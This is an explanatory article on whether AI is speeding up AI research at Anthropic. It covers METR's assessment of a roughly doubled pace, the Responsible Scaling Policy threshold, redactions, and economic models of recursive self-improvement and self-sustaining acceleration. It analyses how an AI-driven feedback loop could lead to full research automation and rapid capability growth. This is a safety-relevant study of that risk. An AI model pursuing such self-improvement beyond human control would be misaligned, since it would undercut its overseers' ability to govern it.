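People usually do their most valuable tasks first, so the tasks they add when work gets faster tend to be worth less. In 2025, Anthropic staff estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise, and much of that work was probably worth less in this way. Examples in Anthropic's survey report include interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

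The time such a task takes gives some idea of its value. Suppose a dashboard would take 25 hours by hand and takes one hour with Claude. If nobody built it by hand but somebody built it with Claude, it was presumably worth between one and 25 hours of an engineer's time. Kwa uses similar reasoning to argue that even barely useful code has at least 4% of the value of ordinary code. The lower limit doesn't hold if people build things for fun, which he considers possible.

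Anthropic also has an example of extra work that seems to have been very valuable. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the company's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 10 hours per fix, which is believable for finding faults in other people's code.

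The example shows that long-neglected work can add up to something important, especially when the benefit comes only after someone has fixed hundreds of small faults. It is weaker evidence about the typical extra task, because Anthropic picked it for being impressive. Its value also depends on how common the errors were. Reducing failures from one request in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand would transform a service, but hardly anyone would notice the same thousandfold reduction if failures had started at one in a million. Before Claude could do the work, Anthropic had evidently not thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. Fewer failed requests make the product better for customers, but they would speed up research directly only if Anthropic's own experiments had been running into the same errors.

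## Has AI progress at Anthropic sped up?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, judging by their benchmark scores. METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that AI is probably responsible for most of this acceleration. Both judgements are very uncertain, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

Anthropic started with its staff's output and estimated how much that should speed up AI progress. METR instead measured how fast the models were improving and then looked for the causes. Anthropic has to answer the same questions for the doubling threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

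### What counts as a doubled pace

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, described AI doubling the rate of progress as "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the first. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the policy's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic has revised the policy twice since version 3.1 but lists no further change to this threshold.

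The clarification sets a much higher threshold. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, which would already have met the threshold under the second reading.

Earlier versions of the policy used a more technical measure, *effective training compute*, which is the amount of compute that older training methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. It rises both when a company uses more chips and when it finds better methods. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate, compressed into one year, would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The old policy called this "dramatic acceleration", and people still use that name for the threshold.

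The current definition is easier to dispute. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. The pace has doubled, but some or all of the increase may have come from hiring better researchers or discovering a better training method. The company can't repeat the year without AI, so it has to estimate how much the models would have improved without AI's help.

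### Anthropic's estimates during 2026

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling out that ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

METR (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up R&D substantially before it could automate the work completely. Anthropic had already published its first estimate of the speedup in April, when it calculated from its staff's answers that AI was speeding up progress less than twofold.

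The next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. Anthropic wrote in it that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated R&D as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes "noticeably less conviction" behind that rating, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests. Anthropic also showed in the report that growth in its models' capabilities was accelerating.

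Anthropic gave METR a more detailed, private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

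METR has a point, because a reader in August couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2x or 1.97x, and only 1.97x would have put the company very close to its own threshold. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, though, since it matched the company's best guess.

Anthropic published two more estimates in the system cards for new models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his AI newsletter that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x, according to Infobae.

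September's "at least 1.5x" is a lower limit and is compatible with a true figure of 2x, so this series does not establish that the speedup fell from almost 2x in August and then recovered. The estimates also measure different things. The August statement was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, while the Haiku figure is comparable with METR's measurement of how much faster the models are improving, whatever the reason.

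### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They mainly asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something would soon stop it.

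Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released, along with sample tasks and records of what its agents had spent on them. It also shared information on how efficiently its training methods use compute and data, how much compute goes into different kinds of training, how many people work at the company, and which advances it credits to which staff. Other records covered surveys, merged code, spending on running agents, and cases where AI had contributed to research on its own.

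METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the topics in advance and left out some particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR didn't use the unreleased models and hadn't asked to, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores.

Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR thinks the two researchers know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment better informed, but it also meant METR got much of its evidence from people who already had views on it. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

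After seeing Anthropic's internal data, most of METR's team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. Some members disagreed. The result surprised METR, which had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and much of AI progress depends on ever larger training runs. A company would probably have to increase its other inputs a great deal to overcome both.

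This conclusion covers well-specified tasks. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work, where Claude has done much worse in tests so far.

### How unreleased models change the trend

METR's main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The second rate is 1.9 times the first. At the old rate, the gains of the past year would have taken about two years.

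Outsiders who follow only product launches miss some of Anthropic's models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models that it has not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR used the date when most of Anthropic's staff could start using each one. That date is also the relevant one for the feedback loop, since a model can help build its successor as soon as staff have it.

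The extra models help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace. In an invented example, a company's models gain 10 points a year until one unusually good model adds another 10, so the pace seems to have doubled to 20 points that year. Later models will go back to gaining 10 points a year if the jump was a one-off, or keep gaining 20 if the pace has changed.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump because their scores continue along the steeper line. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he was always sceptical of this reading. METR is more cautious. It finds that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But all three finished training within about four months, a short period for establishing a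 trend.

The table shows how the estimate depends on the models and assumptions used. All the figures measure acceleration in benchmark scores, without isolating the part due to AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis, with the unreleased models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
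| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa explains that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

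The range is so wide because an index point has no fixed size. Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 100, 110 and 129. The second year's gain is 1.9 times the first. But the distance between the two best models depends on how much harder the most difficult tasks are than the rest, which nobody can measure directly. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the scores imply, the third model's score might be 121, making the second gain only 1.1 times the first. If they are further apart, its score might be 139, making the second gain 2.9 times the first. The models rank the same in all three cases. The data are therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's models have improved than of how much faster they are now improving.

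Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR considered for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make their scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's. Only the first explanation would imply that 1.9x is too high.

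The choice of tasks also matters. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, but he guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He gives more weight to Anthropic's index because coding agents are more likely than mathematical ability to start a feedback loop. That is a good reason to watch it, but computers can often check the results of coding and agent tasks, which makes it easier for Anthropic to train its models on them than on other tasks. If Todd's guess is right, the index rises faster than general ability.

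METR acknowledges this problem and suspects that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But it also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, which an average over a whole year would not fully reflect. The AECI also appears to have grown more slowly at times than the models' real-world effects.

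### Was AI the cause?

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal figures, which are not public, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the trend. Compute that grows at a steady rate still contributes to progress, but it doesn't accelerate it. Suppose each tripling of training compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A company that triples its compute every year then gains 10 points a year from compute. To double that pace through compute alone, the company would have to start increasing its compute ninefold a year.

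That finding concerns the compute used for training. Experiments also need compute, and with more of it researchers could test more ideas even without AI's help.

Hiring is another possible cause. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because implementing an idea took a day or two, and that they try far more with AI. Both accounts could be true, since new staff also use Claude, but they show how little even insiders can observe about the cause. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

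AI progress has also sped up before without agents doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new training method can therefore raise the pace for a while, whether or not AI helped discover it.

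METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement based on all the evidence METR saw, including evidence it can't publish, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, then progress without AI would now be 1.2 times its earlier pace, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as that. Under Greenblatt's central assumptions about compute and research, a 1.7x speedup would require staff to do everything about 3.5 times as fast as they would without AI. That productivity gain is above the range of 1.5x to 3x that seemed reasonable for the spring of 2026, but staff have received several better models since then. In the Slack polls, the gain they reported doubled between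 Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October, to about 12x. The polls are weak evidence, but a true gain of 3.5x by October is plausible.

METR's guess is much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conversion from April, in which doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity. At that rate, a 1.7x speed-up would take a productivity gain of about 15x, more than staff claimed even in the polls. Either Anthropic underestimated how much productivity gains speed up progress, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The first seems more likely, because 40x was already well outside other researchers' estimates.

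Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. His formula gives a forecast like that if the true productivity gain is around 1.5x, his guess for the spring. METR's result is therefore evidence against his productivity guess more than against the formula. But if AI accounts for only a third of the doubling, it would have sped up progress by 1.2x, and Greenblatt would have been about right.

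### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence before publication, including the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and was free to publish its most general conclusions about risk.

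The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to wording that METR quotes. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for applying the RSP at Anthropic, defended them the same day in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he considers the details commercially sensitive, and he fears that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice, though it is still weighing the advantages and drawbacks.

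His argument is strongest for technical details, such as which training methods have improved and by how much, and weaker for facts that don't help a competitor build anything. If headcount doubled in a year, for example, publishing that would help readers judge how much of the acceleration came from hiring, and a rival would learn little that it couldn't estimate from job advertisements. Outsiders don't know what each redaction covers, so they can't tell how much of the removed material is of this kind.

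Outsiders can repeat part of the benchmark analysis with the models Anthropic has released, but they can't verify the scores of Models 2 to 4, confirm that training compute didn't grow faster, or see why METR settled on 80% for AI's share. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

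There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It went from expecting no marked acceleration to estimating a doubling during the work, which would be unlikely if it had set out to confirm a belief. It also published criticism of Anthropic's wording in the August report. However, Anthropic chose METR, supplied the data and decided what to release. Anthropic also had mixed motives. Fast progress attracts investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, but passing its own warning threshold would be awkward because its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

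Outsiders might be able to see the evidence without it becoming public. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Since April, Anthropic's own rules have also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. Anthropic itself invited METR, and McCandlish says the company started that process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate.

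### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In a second document, also from 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' report and the RSP, she gave her own view that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish didn't directly contradict her. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

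The disagreement is partly about how to count AI's contribution. In the earlier example, a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it supplies 8 of the 10 extra points. The left-hand column of results in the table applies if AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace. The right-hand column applies if AI already contributed 1 of the original 10 points, so the pace before any help from AI was 9 points a year.

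| What is compared | No AI contribution earlier | AI contributed 1 of 10 points earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace with AI, against today's pace without it | 20 ÷ 12 = 1.7x | 20 ÷ 11 = 1.8x |
| Pre-AI pace plus everything AI adds today, against the pre-AI pace | 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8x | 18 ÷ 9 = 2.0x |
| Today's whole pace, against the pre-AI pace | 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0x | 20 ÷ 9 = 2.2x |

Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga reports it, uses the comparison in the first row, and on METR's central estimates the result is still below two. The definition quoted from the RSP refers to pre-AI-assisted rates, which fits the other two rows better. The second row includes only the acceleration from AI, while the third includes all acceleration, including any from hiring or new training methods. The second row is probably closest to the policy's purpose, since the threshold is meant to indicate something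 about what AI can do.

On that comparison, the answer depends on whether AI was already helping before October 2025. It very probably was, at least a little, since staff reported a 50% productivity gain that August. If AI contributed one point in ten, which is a modest assumption, the result is exactly 2x.

But the uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than these differences. None of the comparisons comes close to two if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, while all of them exceed two if it has tripled and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase.

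The choice of baseline years adds to the difficulty. Version 3.0 referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, while METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. If reasoning models had already raised the pace by then, as Epoch AI's analysis suggests, today's progress could be well over twice that of 2018 to 2024, but much of the difference would come from a training method rather than from AI doing research. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR suspects, a comparison with those years would instead overstate the speedup.

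The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn of 2026. Cotra's reading is reasonable, and METR's more guarded "plausible" applied to the models of July, before Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. If AI's contribution has kept growing since then, as METR believes, the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold was stronger by the end of October than in July.

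McCandlish said Anthropic's planned report on its own pace will also cover where the company stands against the RSP. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to state which of these comparisons it uses, which years are the baseline, and how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI.

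## Does the speed-up feed on itself?

AI has probably raised the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the pace will keep rising only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. The feedback loop is still too weak for that, according to the most detailed public calculation, though its inputs are rough and plausible changes to them reverse the result.

Suppose a new tool gives every researcher a one-time doubling in speed. Progress speeds up at first, but the easy improvements run out sooner, and before long the company needs the extra effort just to keep up its old pace. It ends up some months ahead of where it would have been, but progressing no faster. In a feedback loop, the improved model makes the researchers faster again, and the outcome depends on whether that further gain outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

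People use the term *recursive self-improvement* for several of these situations. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. Their paper with seven co-authors, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), defines a narrower term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, even if the company adds no staff or chips.

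### When each doubling comes sooner

The standard model of the loop measures the returns to research with a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software is more efficient if a company needs less compute to reach the same capability. At r = 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient. If improvements get harder to find more quickly, r is lower.

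Suppose AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research it does per month, and compute never runs short. For each doubling of efficiency, the total effort so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

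The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | Each doubling takes | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| r = 1 | As long as the last | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |

At r = 2 the intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If a company always needs two months to train and test a new model, its progress could still accelerate for a long time, but it could not reach infinity by a fixed date.

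A loop with r below 1 can still begin with a large jump. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which r is 0.7 and AI takes over all AI research. The first year after that brings 3.5 years' worth of progress without any additional compute. The jump comes from replacing human researchers with much faster AI ones, and progress then slows because r is below 1. The first year might matter more than the eventual slowdown to anyone who has to prepare for the results.

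### What people and chips do to the loop

At Anthropic, people still do part of the research and experiments share a limited supply of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doesn't double research effort. If it multiplies effort by 2^f, with f below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − f) times as long as the last. The loop then sustains itself only if r × f is greater than 1, which makes this product a convenient measure of the loop's strength.

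Suppose AI does all the research work that humans do now, but labour and compute count equally and the supply of chips is fixed. Then f is about 0.5. Even at r = 2 the doublings no longer speed up, and at r = 1 each takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. This may be too pessimistic, since more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

Training compute can also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improved training methods have helped large models more than small ones, cutting the compute needed for the first stage of training 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern holds, some of the methods that AI researchers discover will help little until the company has bought enough chips to train large models with them.

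Acceleration could also stop because AI is good at only some kinds of improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, in which one part of the problem advances quickly and then stalls until the others catch up. They also think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic likewise applies to well-specified tasks.

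### The calculation behind "not currently strong enough"

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

loop strength = r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress)

They estimate r by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. For the last number, they use the historical relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute. Scores rise 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

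The loop then sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code and scores 16 points lower. The authors assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.56, a little over half of what it would need to sustain itself.

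The paper probably overstates the loop's strength for two reasons. It uses a fourfold gain that its authors think is very likely an overestimate, and it treats that gain in people's productivity as a gain in research effort, which also includes compute. If labour and compute count equally, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort, which is about 4.4% per point and lowers the loop's strength to 0.28. The fourfold figure also comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the productivity gain and the 16 points don't describe quite the same models.

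Other choices could make it look weaker. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the authors believe the return has been increasing. They also use one of the lower estimates of software progress. The table repeats their calculation with other estimates they list, always assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
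|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (first stage of training, frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, the observed 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. That combination is doubtful, because research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold a year since coding agents became common, which would make r lower. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents and similar tools in-house had risen 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An r of about 1 is a reasonable central guess, but anything from 0.8 to 2 is consistent with the published estimates.

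A loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace considerably. At a strength of 0.56, each software improvement leads to another 0.56 of an improvement through AI's help with research, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, until the total approaches 2.3. If Anthropic kept adding staff and chips at its old rate, its software progress would eventually settle at 2.3 times the old pace. At a strength of 0.28, it would settle at 1.4 times.

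### Do METR's findings change the inputs?

The paper came out in July 2026 and a later version followed in September, both before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The most obvious new input is the Slack poll, in which the gain staff reported doubled to about 12x in the few months between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model.

If research effort doubled between those two models, the loop would sustain itself as long as the newer one scored no more than about 4.5 ECI points higher. But the poll asked about people's own productivity. If labour counts for half, doubling that productivity raises research effort only 1.4-fold, and the limit falls to about 2 points. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in less than a year and a half before that, so a few months probably brought more than 2. So even if the answers were accurate, the poll doesn't show that the loop has passed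 the threshold.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace is better evidence, but it describes the result of the loop and not its strength. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the productivity gain that would explain it:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI help doesn't speed up. Software must therefore have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, she continues with 2 to 3 times.
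2. Research on software needs both labour and compute. If they matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the remaining improvements are harder to find. Holding the new pace takes still more labour, so she arrives at about 10 times.

Cotra means that researchers would have to do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Her 10x is close to the staff's own 12x, but nearly three times the 3.5x that Greenblatt's assumptions give if AI is responsible for 80% of the doubling. Her figure is higher than Greenblatt's mostly because of her third step and because she credits AI with the entire doubling.

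Even Cotra's figure doesn't raise the average return above the threshold. Ten times the labour would raise research effort about 3.2-fold. Anthropic's best model in October presumably scored at least as high as Opus 4.8, so that gain was spread over at least 16 points and averaged at most about 7% per point. But the loop's strength today depends on the most recent gains. If research effort rose from 1.8 to 3.2 times its original level over the last 4 points alone, the return was about 14% per point, just below the threshold.

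METR's findings also bear on r. Its staff saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this result significant despite the report's limitations. But according to Infobae, METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, r has not fallen sharply, but one would also expect a year without a bottleneck at r = 0.9.

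The November evidence makes a self-sustaining loop more likely than the paper's calculation suggested. On central assumptions, the loop is still below the threshold, but probably closer to it than in early 2026.

### From the doubling to forecasts for 2027

Some observers expect AI to start improving itself without human help soon. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simply extending it implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but she stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

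Forecasts from the index depend heavily on the assumed curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a technology, passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Neither forecast covers when Claude will do the work alone, because people still supervise the tasks it leads.

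Most forecasts made before METR's report were for slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with a strong record gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is a much lower bar than full automation.

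The technology writer Ramez Naam is far more sceptical. In September 2026 he argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate a shortfall of only 1.8 times. In their model, a shortfall as large as Naam's would mean AI had raised Anthropic's total research effort by 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, not fourfold. That smaller increase isn't absurd, since with labour counting for half, it corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.6 to 2.6 times, close to the range that seemed reasonable for staff in the spring of 2026. It fits less well with METR's later view that AI accounts for most of a doubled pace.

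Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to their own development but expects the loop to stay weak, with progress looking more like a straight line than an exponential curve. It argues that complex systems get harder to improve, and that adding agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and wasted work. Anthropic saw a small example of this when its agents settled on similar ideas until people gave them different starting points.

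Anthropic takes the opposite view in its essay. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people would spend most of their time on the few per cent of the work that needs their judgement. This claim goes too far. If people have to do 5% of the original work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 20-fold. That would be enormous, but the speed-up would stop compounding as the company neared the limit. It can compound indefinitely only if the part of the work that needs people keeps shrinking.

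The forecasters and the sceptics can agree that Anthropic's pace has doubled but disagree about how much the next few improvements will add. The 2027 forecasts depend on better models taking over the remaining human work, including judgement, before harder research and scarce chips cancel out the benefit. The sceptics assume that the remaining work is harder to automate than what AI has already taken over. AI could fully automate the research in 2027 and the feedback loop could still die out, because AI would still face diminishing returns.

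### Why new evidence may not settle it

In July 2025, CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts at a workshop to work out where they disagreed. Participants had four different pictures of automated AI research in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the productivity gain grows from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond as bottlenecks give way.
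- **Fizzle:** automation proceeds in the same way, but each increase in research yields too little progress to keep the acceleration going.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres, resist automation and set the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding new kinds of work that progress depends on and AI can't yet do.

All four can look alike early on. In each, Anthropic's index would rise, staff would report growing productivity, and the models would improve faster for a while. Because the index uses a fixed list of tasks, it would be especially likely to miss an expanding pie.

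The workshop's participants could also explain away evidence against their own position. If a model is bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress may blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, the second person expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The sceptic replies that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

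CSET's report suggests tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting strategy. Claude has largely mastered engineering and runs experiments well when someone else specifies them, but it is still unreliable at proposing ideas. The pace so far favours the forecasters, though the workshop's participants warned that clear data on the final stages may arrive only shortly before full automation.

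A better test would measure the return directly. Anthropic could give similar research teams different generations of Claude and compare how much progress each team made with the same compute. If the gain per ECI point rose from one generation to the next, the loop would be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such trials, and for figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. These data would narrow the dispute about the present, but they might not reveal a future bottleneck before Anthropic ran into it.

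### The route through money

The loop's second route is revenue, which pays for larger training runs and more experiments. Anthropic says its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Coding tools account for much of the company's appeal to businesses. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already operating at AI companies, although they expect larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

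Spending has to grow very fast just to keep progress steady. The training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds about 9 to 10 ECI points a year according to the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use. A company that wants the same contribution next year must multiply its compute by four or five again. Chips get cheaper far more slowly than that, so the company has to spend more each year.

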